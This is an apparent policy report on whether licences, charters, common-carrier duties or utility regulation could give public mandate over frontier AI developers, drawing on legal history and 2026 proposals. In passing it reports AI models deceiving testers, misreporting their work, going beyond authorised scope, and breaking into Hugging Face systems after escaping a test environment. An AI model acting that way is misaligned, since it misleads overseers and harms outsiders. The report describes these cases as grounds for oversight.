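# Public utility, common carrier and licensing regulation as sources of public mandate over AI developers

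## The decisions at stake and the three legal instruments

Governments use three legal instruments, licensing, common carriage and public utility regulation, to control private businesses that the public depends on. A business that needs a licence may operate only with official permission, which comes with conditions and can be withdrawn. A common carrier, such as a railway or a telephone company, must serve every lawful customer on equal and reasonable terms. A commission continuously controls the prices, investment and service of a public utility, such as an electricity company. Governments developed these instruments for ferries, warehouses, railways, power lines and broadcasters. In recent years legislators, scholars and AI executives have discussed using them for frontier developers, the companies that build AI models among the most capable of their time.

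OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, as the Washington research institute CSIS recounts in *Toward a Federal Framework*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since described a future in which intelligence is a utility like electricity or water. The law professor Ganesh Sitaraman quotes that remark at the start of *AI as a Public Utility* (2026) and observes that the idea has become more common. These proposals raise the question of who decides what happens with the most capable AI models, and who gave them the right to decide.

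### What frontier developers decide

AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to train a larger model, whether to use it in their own research, whether to release it, who gets access, what to charge, and when to pause.

Training comes first, and it can affect outsiders before a product exists. In August 2026 OpenAI paused one kind of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It had just found that one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

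That breach also shows why internal use belongs on the list. A developer can use a model in its own research months before customers see it, and the model may speed up work on its successor. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reports from the model's safety document that OpenAI used GPT-6.2 Astra internally and judged it to have reached the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rulebook for severe risks, a model reaches that threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024.

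OpenAI itself decided who could use GPT-6 Astra and what they would pay. It launched the model on 3 September 2026, first to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and then to paying subscribers. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers because it rated the model "Critical", meaning that it might be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In November OpenAI cut the standard price of Astra for software developers by 20 per cent and offered the fastest version only to subscribers paying $500 a month, according to the Russian site the-geek.ru in *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*.

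Companies can also judge similar risks differently. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was pausing some model work. Days earlier its rival Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough for it to continue, as Axios described in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave each a commercial stake in how it judged the risks.

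Most of the law that already applies to AI developers leaves decisions with them and attaches duties or liability to those decisions. Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argues that product liability and other long-standing laws already cover how these companies build and sell their systems. *Of course the government should regulate AI*, a column in the Los Angeles Times, endorses her view. California and New York have passed laws requiring developers to publish the safety frameworks they follow. The federal government can also override a company's choice of customers. On 12 June 2026, CSIS notes, it used an export control directive to bar people without US citizenship from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. But the order that the White House issued the same month on testing models before release was voluntary.

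### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

On Monday 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The Wall Street Journal had broken the story earlier that day (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users about its work (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The newspaper's report did not identify them (Free Press Journal,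 *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

Jain explained the decision, but the power to make such decisions lies higher up in the company. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions on whether to deploy a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and may reject its advice or act without it. A board committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board may reverse them. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework, so the details may have changed by late September.

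Nobody outside OpenAI had a formal say in the decision. No statute required the company to ask a regulator's permission to release the model or to explain why it would not release it, and customers who had planned around an October launch had no forum in which to object. Outside testers do have a part in these launches. For the successor model, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio found that an early variant, running without OpenAI's separate biological filters, rarely refused requests on a test about evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every one. The finding evidently led OpenAI to change the product, but SecureBio had no power to stop the launch.

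OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, fifty days after dropping its predecessor, GPT-6.1. In the interval, it briefly paused training of its most capable systems, then resumed it with the models cut off from the internet, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). By OpenAI's account, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its makers intend), but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Accurate reporting was one of the two points on which GPT-6.1 had failed. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 on this point, and OpenAI may have had good reason to think the remaining fault tolerable. Outsiders cannot check, because OpenAI has not published the threshold a model must meet.

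The argument for a public mandate is that a company free to withhold its own model is also free to release it, and many of the people who bear the risk of a release never agreed to it. The September decision would not justify a mandate by itself. Firms drop products every week without asking anyone, and a company that withholds its own model on safety grounds has probably benefited the public.

### Permits and mandates

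A public mandate is authority to act that comes from the public through its institutions. OpenAI has acknowledged the need for something like this. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, the company said that whether to proceed with fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems would build their successors without human direction, must depend on human control and "informed democratic choices". In that statement, OpenAI did not say how the public would make those choices or who would determine that they had been made.

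This report uses four conditions as a working test of whether a decision carries a public mandate. They are drawn from ordinary expectations of administrative law, and no court applies them as a doctrine.

1. A statute grants the authority. Elected legislators have voted to give someone the power to decide, and voters can hold them to account for it.
2. The decision comes before the act. A judgment delivered after a release can compensate the injured or punish the company, but it cannot authorise what has already happened.
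3. The deciding body publishes its standards, and affected people can be heard. They need to know what the decision will turn on, and they need a chance to contest it.
4. Someone else can review the decision and reverse it, whether a court, an appeal body or the legislature.

The GPT-6.1 decision meets little of this. OpenAI did decide before release, though after it had trained the model. It acted on its own authority, gave the public its reasons afterwards, and answered to its own board. Khan rightly insists on liability law, which meets the first and last conditions, but courts usually apply it after the harm. The accord that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed at the White House in September 2026 called for internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to oversee AI development, but the Los Angeles Times columnist found no mention of government oversight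 in it. The AI researcher Gary Marcus read it as an agreement "not to give the public a voice". The president attended the signing, but the accord had no statute or hearing behind it.

A permit gives a developer much less than a public mandate. It is official permission to do what the law otherwise forbids, and it can be granted without consulting the public. Suppose a minister could approve a new model by private letter, on criteria known only to the ministry, with no hearing or appeal. The developer would have its permit and could truthfully tell customers that the government had approved the model, but the people exposed to the model would have had no more say than before.

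English law faced this problem early. Elizabeth I gave a courtier, Edward Darcy, the sole right to import, make and sell playing cards in England. When a London haberdasher named Allein sold his own cards, Darcy sued, and his lawyers defended the monopoly partly as a way to keep servants and apprentices from idling over cards. In Darcy v. Allein, often called the Case of Monopolies, the judges refused around 1602 to uphold the grant. In 1624 Parliament passed the Statute of Monopolies, which declared most such grants void but made an exception for new inventions. Darcy had the queen's permit and a stated purpose of protecting the public, but Parliament had not consented to the monopoly, which harmed his competitors and customers.

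### Businesses "affected with a public interest"

To decide whether a legislature could impose prices, duties and conditions on a private company, American courts drew on an idea from seventeenth-century England. In his treatise on seaports, the judge and legal writer Sir Matthew Hale wrote that the owner of a private wharf could generally set his own charges. But if ships had to use that wharf, either because the Crown had licensed no other or because the port had no other, the owner could take only reasonable charges, because the wharf had become "affected with a publick interest". Both situations matter for the argument about licences, and in the first the government itself had closed the market. In Allnutt v. Inglis (1810), Lord Ellenborough applied similar reasoning to a London dock company that had an exclusive statutory privilege to store certain imported wines, holding that a firm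 that takes the benefit of a monopoly must serve on reasonable terms.

The United States Supreme Court took up Hale's phrase in Munn v. Illinois (1877). Grain from the Midwest passed through Chicago's warehouses on its way east. Nine firms controlled the warehouses and agreed on prices among themselves. Illinois responded in 1871 with a statute that capped storage charges, required the large Chicago warehouses to accept grain without discriminating between customers, and required their operators to obtain a licence. The state prosecuted Munn and Scott for operating without a licence and charging above the cap. The firm argued that Illinois was taking its property without due process of law, which the Fourteenth Amendment forbids.

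The Court sided with the state by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Morrison Waite reasoned that owners who devote property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control of that use for as long as they continue it. He recognised that legislatures might abuse this power and answered that "the people must resort to the polls, not to the courts". Justice Stephen Field, dissenting, warned that the principle would leave all property and business at the mercy of a legislative majority.

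For the next half-century the courts tried to contain that danger by sorting businesses into those affected with a public interest and those that were not. They did this badly, accepting grain elevators and fire insurance but refusing theatre tickets, employment agencies and petrol. In New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann (1932) the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required anyone starting an ice business to get a permit based on public need.

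Two years later, Nebbia v. New York ended the practice of sorting businesses into those "affected with a public interest" and those that were not. Milk prices had collapsed in the Depression, and after a legislative committee held thirteen public hearings and heard 254 witnesses, New York set up a board to fix milk prices. The board ordered shops to charge nine cents a quart. Leo Nebbia, a grocer in Rochester, sold two quarts and a five-cent loaf of bread together for eighteen cents, and the state convicted him. Justice Owen Roberts, writing for a majority of five to four, conceded that the dairy industry was not a public utility and that Nebbia held no monopoly. But he wrote that "there is no closed class or category of businesses affected with a public interest," and that a state could regulate any business, including its prices, if the law had a reasonable relation to a proper purpose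 and was neither arbitrary nor discriminatory. The Court did not formally overrule New State Ice, but it abandoned that decision's reasoning.

Under these cases, legislatures may fix prices, impose service duties or require a licence without first proving that an industry is a monopoly. Roberts read the Fifth Amendment, which binds Congress, in the same way. Whether AI models have the economic features of a utility therefore matters more for the wisdom of such a law than for its validity under the due process clauses. Other constitutional objections, including free speech, remain open. Neither case requires a legislature to act, or gives a president or an agency a power that no statute has granted.

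### Three instruments, three questions

The Illinois statute of 1871 is a useful example because it contained simple forms of a licence, a duty to serve and a price control. A licence determines who may operate a business, a duty to serve determines whom it must serve, and a price control limits what it may charge.

Licensing determines whether a firm may act at all, so the public body's strongest power is to refuse permission. The reach of licensing depends on what the legislature requires permission for. An operator licence lets a company do a type of business under set conditions, and can be withdrawn. A model approval would cover one AI model and be needed before its developer trains it, uses it internally or releases it.

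Common carriage determines whom a firm must serve. A carrier that offers its service to the public may not favour some lawful customers over others or set unreasonable terms. The duty has little bearing on whether the firm should be in business, and it does not give a regulator authority over what the firm builds.

Public utility regulation sets prices, investment and standards of service. It is ongoing, often supervised by a permanent commission, and may also include a licence to enter the market and a duty to serve. In American history it covered businesses from railways and telephones to blacksmiths and slaughterhouses. Sitaraman finds no single test for which businesses came under it, only a family resemblance among them. They tended to provide services that other activities depend on, in markets where competition worked poorly. Legislators also wanted to prevent overcharging and favouritism,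 get infrastructure built and extend service to everyone.

The instruments bear very unevenly on the six decisions.

| Decision | Licence | Common carriage | Utility regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a larger model | Can require permission first | Little effect | Commission can examine the investment |
| Use it internally | Can require permission first | Little effect, as there is no outside customer | Commission can police favours to the firm's own businesses |
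| Release it | Can require permission first | Applies once the firm offers the service | Commission can set service standards |
| Choose who gets access | Conditions can restrict or widen access | Central concern | Usually a duty to serve |
| Set prices | Usually left to the firm | Must be reasonable | Central concern |
| Pause | Regulator can suspend the licence | Stopping service to some customers may breach the duty | Firm may need consent to withdraw a service |

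The last row shows a conflict between the instruments. A licensing authority concerned with safety wants developers to be able to stop service quickly to any customer. Carriers and utilities have traditionally owed the public continuity, and a regulator in that tradition would scrutinize a firm that cut people off. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have been lawful under any of the three, since the company had not yet offered the model to anyone. Withdrawing a model on which hospitals and software firms already relied would be a harder case, and reserving its best cybersecurity functions for a few selected customers would be hard to reconcile with a duty to treat customers alike.

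## Licences and charters to operate as an AI developer

An operator licence would require a public decision on whether a company may develop AI at all, before the company makes any of the choices that frontier developers now make for themselves. A charter is an operator licence that also sets rules for how the company runs itself, such as who sits on its board.

### Altman's request and the drafts that followed

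The best-known call for such a licence came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would write, Altman proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests for specific dangers, such as a model copying itself onto outside computers. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who also testified, preferred rules for particular uses of AI to a new agency. Some critics suspected Altman of wanting a barrier against smaller rivals, though he told the senators that the rules should leave small companies and open-source projects alone.

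The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published an outline for legislation that September. Companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would have had to register with an independent oversight body. A licence would have required them to manage risks, test models before deployment, govern their data and report incidents. The body could have audited applicants, and its staff would have worked under strict conflict-of-interest rules. The senators set no numerical threshold for who had to apply.

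In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a full model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have sorted AI systems into four tiers of concern and required permits from a new agency for work on those of most concern. Makers of narrow tools such as fraud detectors could have claimed an exemption on a short form. The permits mainly covered systems rather than companies, so the bill was closer to model approval than to the licence Altman had described. No member of Congress took it up.

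By then Altman's own enthusiasm for licensing was fading. In 2023 he had suggested licensing and testing requirements for the release of models above a capability threshold, but in May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be "disastrous" for American leadership. On 30 November 2026 he partly returned to his earlier position. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to progress past successive capability thresholds, and that shared standards would keep the more cautious companies from falling behind. A public licence would fit that position, but so would letting an industry body or the company itself judge whether the safeguards are sufficient.

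### From application to revocation

Legislators who want to license AI developers must first decide which companies have to apply. A common test is how much computation a developer used to train a model. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar use it in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September 2026 and which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that the House version defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold the department's secretary would adjust every year. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about twice that much to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, so the starting threshold would cover models far behind today's best.

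Computing power has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. But it has become a poorer guide to capability, because developers now get large gains by letting a model reason for longer when it answers, or by training a small model on a large one's answers. Neither method adds much to the computing power counted.

Revenue is easier to audit. A discussion draft summarised by the Office of Rep. Trahan would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to write, follow and publish a safety framework. That test would not have covered Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which investors valued at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product to sell. A valuation test would cover it, but valuations of private companies come from occasional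 funding rounds and change with investors' mood. Such a test would also cover a large retailer with a small AI team.

A company that meets the test then applies, describing its owners, managers, finances and safety procedures. The agency investigates, takes comments and grants or refuses the licence. For existing developers, the licence's conditions would probably matter more than whether the agency grants it. If the agency refused OpenAI or Google on its first day, it would cut off services that hundreds of millions of people use, so it would probably license them and then try to change how they behave. It could inspect them, fine them, order them to stop a particular activity, or suspend their licences.

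When a licence expires, the company has to show why it should be renewed, whereas a regulator that wants to revoke a licence with no end date must find grounds and defend them in court. A short term lets the public reconsider more often, but makes it harder for the company to borrow for data centres that take many years to pay off.

### The National AI Charter Act framework

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, published a plan on 1 October 2026 to require federal charters for AI companies. Her office's announcement, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Swenson, 2026), explains that every AI company would need one to do business in the United States. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. Congress would have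 to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more. A new National AI Charter Authority would decide on smaller companies, oversee compliance and manage federal testing. Charter fees would pay for the authority, and a bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise it. Every charter would need fresh approval after ten years.

The charter would also require each company to give board seats to a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and to appoint an independent chief safety officer who reported to the board. Executives would have to certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Companies would have to recognise unions and bargain with them, and would have a legal duty to identify and prevent systemic risks and public harm. The three board seats would give outsiders information and a voice, but not usually a majority,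 and much would depend on who chose the public-interest advocate.

Structural separation would have the largest commercial consequences. A company could own AI infrastructure, such as chips and cloud computing, or AI systems, but not both. Chartered AI companies could not operate in search or social media, or own businesses in sectors including retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. At a conference on 1 December, Jayapal confirmed that Amazon Web Services would have to divest either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems, according to *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026).

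High-risk systems would also need to be tested in isolated government facilities and then approved by the federal government before release. Safety inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. Other terms cover copyright, surveillance data and pay. Civil penalties and a tax on certain uses of data would fund payments to Americans that Jayapal calls AI Bonds. States could keep stricter rules, and their attorneys general could enforce the federal ones.

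Jayapal covers all of this in one charter because she thinks the harms have common causes in market structure and in business models that depend on surveillance. In her office's account, lobbyists have defeated separate bills on privacy, children's safety and competition by dividing their supporters. In her Capitol Forum op-ed, *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), she argued that the charter would let the government hold companies accountable before they caused harm. But under such a broad charter, a pay dispute and a model that escapes its operators' control could both put a company's charter at risk. The regulator would have to decide how much each should count, and a company under investigation could plausibly claim that the government was using one kind of breach to punish it for another.

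The plan remains a framework, though some coverage, including Common Dreams, called it a bill. Broadband Breakfast reported on 28 November that Jayapal had not introduced a bill, and Saxena still described a framework on 4 December. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so any bill would almost certainly have to wait for the next Congress, which Democrats will control. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive his own bill then. President Trump, who could veto either bill, opposes such restrictions, and his Executive Order 14409 ruled out mandatory licensing of new models before their release.

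### The national bank charter

Jayapal modelled the charter on national bank charters. Lina Khan, who endorsed the framework, also compared AI developers to banks, as well as to drug makers and nuclear operators, all of which have long had to meet public terms before doing business. Banks are the closest match, because the government licenses the bank itself and does not approve each loan.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, has granted national bank charters since the Civil War. The president appoints the Comptroller and the Senate confirms the appointment, but Congress does not vote on individual banks. The organisers of a new bank apply to the OCC and publish a notice, and the public normally has thirty days to comment. The OCC can also hold a hearing. Under its published rules, it considers whether the organisers know banking law, whether the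 managers are competent, whether the bank has enough capital, and whether it can expect to make a profit and run safely. The bank may open only after it has met the conditions of a preliminary approval.

An applicant refused a bank charter can go to court. In Camp v. Pitts (1973), the organisers of a proposed bank in Hartsville, South Carolina, challenged a refusal that the Comptroller had explained in a short letter. The Supreme Court held that judges should review the decision on the agency's own record and send it back if the record did not support it, without deciding the application themselves. The chartering procedure meets the four conditions fairly well, because a statute authorises it, the decision comes before the bank opens, the standards are public and outsiders can comment, and a court can set the decision aside.

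The public sees much less once the bank is open. Examiners' reports are confidential, and a bank may not publish its own without permission, although the OCC publishes its formal enforcement orders. Secrecy is useful in banking because news of a weakness can start a run. Some findings about AI developers, such as an unrepaired security flaw, would also deserve secrecy. The case for secrecy is much weaker for a finding that a model misreports its work, because customers could use that information to protect themselves.

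The terms of the two charters also differ. National bank charters originally lasted twenty years but have had no end date since 1927. Banking law requires a national bank's directors to be US citizens and most of them to live near the bank, but it reserves no board seats for workers or the public.

The government very rarely takes a bank's charter away as a punishment. In 1992 Congress required the Comptroller to open proceedings on ending the charter of any national bank convicted of money laundering. Twenty years later HSBC admitted failing to stop Mexican drug cartels from laundering money through it. The Justice Department accepted $1.9 billion and did not prosecute. Lanny Breuer, who headed its criminal division, said a prosecution would almost certainly have led to HSBC losing its American banking licence and could have destabilised the banking system. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded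 guilty to a conspiracy that included money laundering. It paid about $3 billion and the Comptroller capped the growth of its American retail banks, but the banks kept their charters.

### When legislatures voted on each company

Under Jayapal's plan, Congress would charter the largest AI companies itself instead of delegating the decision to an official like the Comptroller. This would revive the older practice of chartering by legislature. Dayen (2026), in *Organized Money*, introduces a podcast interview with Jayapal by calling corporate charters an "old but reliable" method of regulation. In the early United States, anyone who wanted to form a corporation usually needed a special act of a state legislature. The act named the company, set out its powers and often fixed its duties. Legislators voted on these acts publicly and were accountable to voters at elections.

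State legislatures also sold favours. In 1812 the promoters of a new Bank of America in New York offered the state a large payment for a charter. Amid accusations that they were also bribing legislators, Governor Daniel Tompkins suspended the legislature for nearly two months, but it granted the charter when it returned. New York's constitution of 1821 then required a two-thirds majority for every new corporation. This let a minority block a charter, which probably raised the price of the last few votes. In New Jersey the Camden and Amboy Railroad gave the state company shares and a guaranteed income in return for protection from competitors on the route between New York and Philadelphia. The public benefited from the state's income, but passengers paid for it through their fares.

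New York gave up the practice for banks in 1838, when its Free Banking Act let anyone open a bank who met general terms the legislature had set in advance. Congress drew on that system when it created national bank charters in 1863. Jayapal has therefore combined the bank charter with the kind of vote the charter's designers were trying to avoid.

Congress has twice decided whether one powerful company should continue. It let the charter of the first Bank of the United States lapse in 1811, when the vice-president broke a Senate tie by voting against renewal. In 1832 it voted to renew the second bank's charter, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed the bill and made the bank a central issue in his successful re-election campaign. Few companies have come closer to a national vote on their existence. Yet the bank was paying Senator Daniel Webster, one of its chief defenders, as its lawyer. In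 December 1833 he complained in a letter to its president that his retainer had not been "renewed or refreshed as usual".

A vote on each company's charter can give a clear mandate, and opponents of the Second Bank of the United States had a better claim to one than most regulators do. The method works less well for a whole industry. The research firm CB Insights counted 498 private AI companies worth at least $1 billion worldwide in August 2025. The Congress that sat in 2023 and 2024 enacted fewer than 300 laws, so it would probably have had to charter most of those companies in bundles that few members had read.

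Approval by Congress also offers less protection against arbitrary decisions than approval by an agency. In INS v. Chadha (1983) the Supreme Court held that Congress can change legal rights only through a bill that both houses pass and present to the president. A charter for a single company would therefore need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and it could need sixty Senate votes to get past a filibuster. Members would not have to follow published criteria or hear objectors, and courts could overturn the result only on constitutional grounds. A senator could ask for a data centre in exchange for a vote, and a president could ask for a chatbot that treats him more favourably. AI companies and their investors already have the means to bargain, since Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million in 2025.

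Congress could keep most of the democratic benefit by voting on a common set of terms for all large developers and leaving an authority to apply them to each case. That would bring the plan back close to the bank charter.

### Who counts as an AI company

Broadband Breakfast points out that the framework does not define "AI company". Congress would have to define the term first, because the definition determines which businesses need a charter and which must break themselves up.

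Who needs a charter would depend on the definition of an AI company. On the same day that Jayapal said Amazon's cloud division would have to choose between infrastructure and AI systems, Jeff Bezos unveiled a chip for AI work and Ergo, an Amazon model that anyone can download. He invited customers to modify Ergo and build it into their own products. If modifying a model makes its owner an AI company, a hospital that adapts Ergo to summarise patient records would need a charter, with a union representative on its board. If only the original developer counts, a company could take a powerful open model, train it further and sell it without a charter. The ban on retail would also force Amazon to give up either its AI systems or its shop.

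A narrow definition would tie the charter to building models above some threshold of computing power or spending, with a separate rule for substantial modification. That would leave out most of the chatbots and surveillance pricing that Jayapal also wants to control, since companies often run these on models that others have built. A broad definition would cover them, but it would also make the charter authority regulate ordinary software. She could write two levels of charter, but the framework currently divides companies at a valuation of $1 billion, which is a poor guide to which of them build dangerous models.

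### Whether a regulator would dare to revoke

Jayapal's office promises that AI companies which refuse the terms, break them or endanger the public will "get shut down". Under Sanders and Casar's bill, companies could lose authorisation to operate and forfeit assets and intellectual property connected with a violation, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Sanders and Casar call this the "corporate death penalty" in their own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Such threats work only if companies believe that a regulator would carry them out, and the bank cases give them reason to doubt it.

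The accounting firm Arthur Andersen did lose its right to audit public companies. In June 2002 a jury convicted it of obstructing justice during the investigation of Enron, an energy company whose books it had audited. Federal rules bar convicted felons from auditing public companies, and Andersen gave up its licences that August. Its clients moved to the four other large accounting firms. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm to restore, so the public still had four large auditors instead of five.

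If an AI developer lost its licence, many of its customers could probably move to a competitor, provided competitors had the computing capacity to serve them. Its creditors would have a harder time. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion column, says Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable. Without a licence, the company would owe the money with no way to earn it. The column argues from these figures that Congress should create a licensing system before Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public, since every new investor adds to the pressure against a pause. The argument about timing is persuasive, because a regulator can refuse or restrict a company much more easily before pension funds own part of it.

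Some legislators already expect pressure for a rescue. Casar and Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, led work on a draft resolution declaring that Congress must refuse to bail out companies hit by an AI crash. Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself* reports that the resolution compares the possible damage with the 2008 financial crisis. A large developer's lawyers would make the same comparison to an official about to revoke its charter.

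Banking has a partial answer. When a bank runs out of capital and loses its charter, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, usually sells its accounts to another bank, often over a weekend. Customers keep their money, and the regulator can act without causing a panic. No public body has the power or the staff to do this for an AI developer. Congress could create one with authority to keep existing models running while it stopped work on new ones. Because customers depend mainly on models they already use and much of the danger lies in the next one, a regulator could withdraw the right to train without cutting off hospitals. It could also cap a developer's computing power until it complied, a penalty like the one the OCC imposed on TD Bank. These smaller penalties are more believable threats than a shutdown, and companies would probably fear them more.

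### Regulating large developers without a licence

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in June 2025, policy researcher Dean Ball and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose an alternative to licensing. The law would single out a few very large developers by a feature of the company, such as annual spending on AI research and development, for which they suggest a possible threshold of $1 billion. Those companies would owe duties covering their whole operation, but no company would need permission to start or continue operating.

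The case for regulating AI developers rather than individual models rests partly on the weakness of computing power as a test and partly on how developers work. A company may produce many versions of a model, use some only internally, and combine them with other software, so it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. Many of the risks also come from the company's general conduct, including how it guards its models against theft, what it lets them do inside its own laboratories, and whether its staff can report problems. A spending threshold would cover a developer that had not yet sold anything, and it would exempt start-ups and university laboratories.

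California has adopted part of this approach. Its 2025 law on frontier AI places the heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size.

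A legislature could use a spending threshold to decide who must apply for a licence, but Ball and Ramakrishnan, unlike Jayapal, would not require prior permission. Their approach avoids the problem of revocation, because there is no charter to take away, and it gives a president or a senator no approval to trade for favours. It also leaves the developer to decide whether to train and release a model, so by itself it fails the second condition of a public mandate. If it had applied to GPT-6.1 Astra, the law could have required OpenAI to publish the safety threshold that the model failed to meet, and outsiders could have checked its successor against the same threshold, but OpenAI would still have made both decisions.

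Under the draft that Trahan's office summarised, large developers would need no licence, but the federal government would license the private organisations that check their safety work.

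## Government approval of each powerful model

Under a system of model approval, a developer needs a public body's permission for each powerful model, however good its record as a company. Similarly, an airline with a valid operating licence may not fly passengers in an aircraft whose design the aviation authority has not certified.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out an early version of the idea for AI. Its two dozen authors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper recommends that governments start with safety standards and reporting duties. Because fines for breaking the standards would come only after the fact, it also considers requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps to develop one at all. It argues that licences are justified only where evidence points to large-scale harm and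 weaker rules look inadequate, and it warns that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. It also cites a January 2022 poll in which 52 per cent of respondents supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, and a later survey that put support at 70 per cent.

### Before training, before internal use, before release

Permission before training is the only kind of approval that can prevent a dangerous capability from being created. The regulator cannot test a model before it exists, so it has to judge the developer's preparations. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a developer might have to show that it can protect the model from theft, keeps a register of safety incidents, and has assessed the risks of the training run. The regulator would then catch poor security, which matters early because a thief could copy a half-trained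 model before the developer adds safeguards. However, it would miss most of the capabilities the model turns out to have.

If a developer needs approval before using a model internally, regulators can base their decision on tests of the working model. This requirement also covers models that are never sold, such as one a company keeps in-house to design its next model.

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 shows how hard it is to choose when approval should be required, because OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, as Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) recounts. Review before release would have come too late. Review before internal use might also have come too late, because OpenAI needed the tests to learn what the models could do. The regulator would therefore have to approve the conditions of testing too. Anderljung and colleagues mention a precedent in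 aviation. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it, and it flies under restrictions. For AI, a workable rule might require permission before a developer connects a model to the internet or lets staff use it for ordinary work.

Approval before release guards against misuse by outsiders, who will ask a model for things its developer's staff never would. The regulator can also test the model with the filters customers will encounter. It has to test the version the developer will sell. SecureBio tested two variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that behaved so differently that a verdict on either would have been wrong for the other. The approval decision matters most when a developer lets anyone download a model, because nobody can recall the copies.

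### How regulators approve aircraft, drugs and reactors

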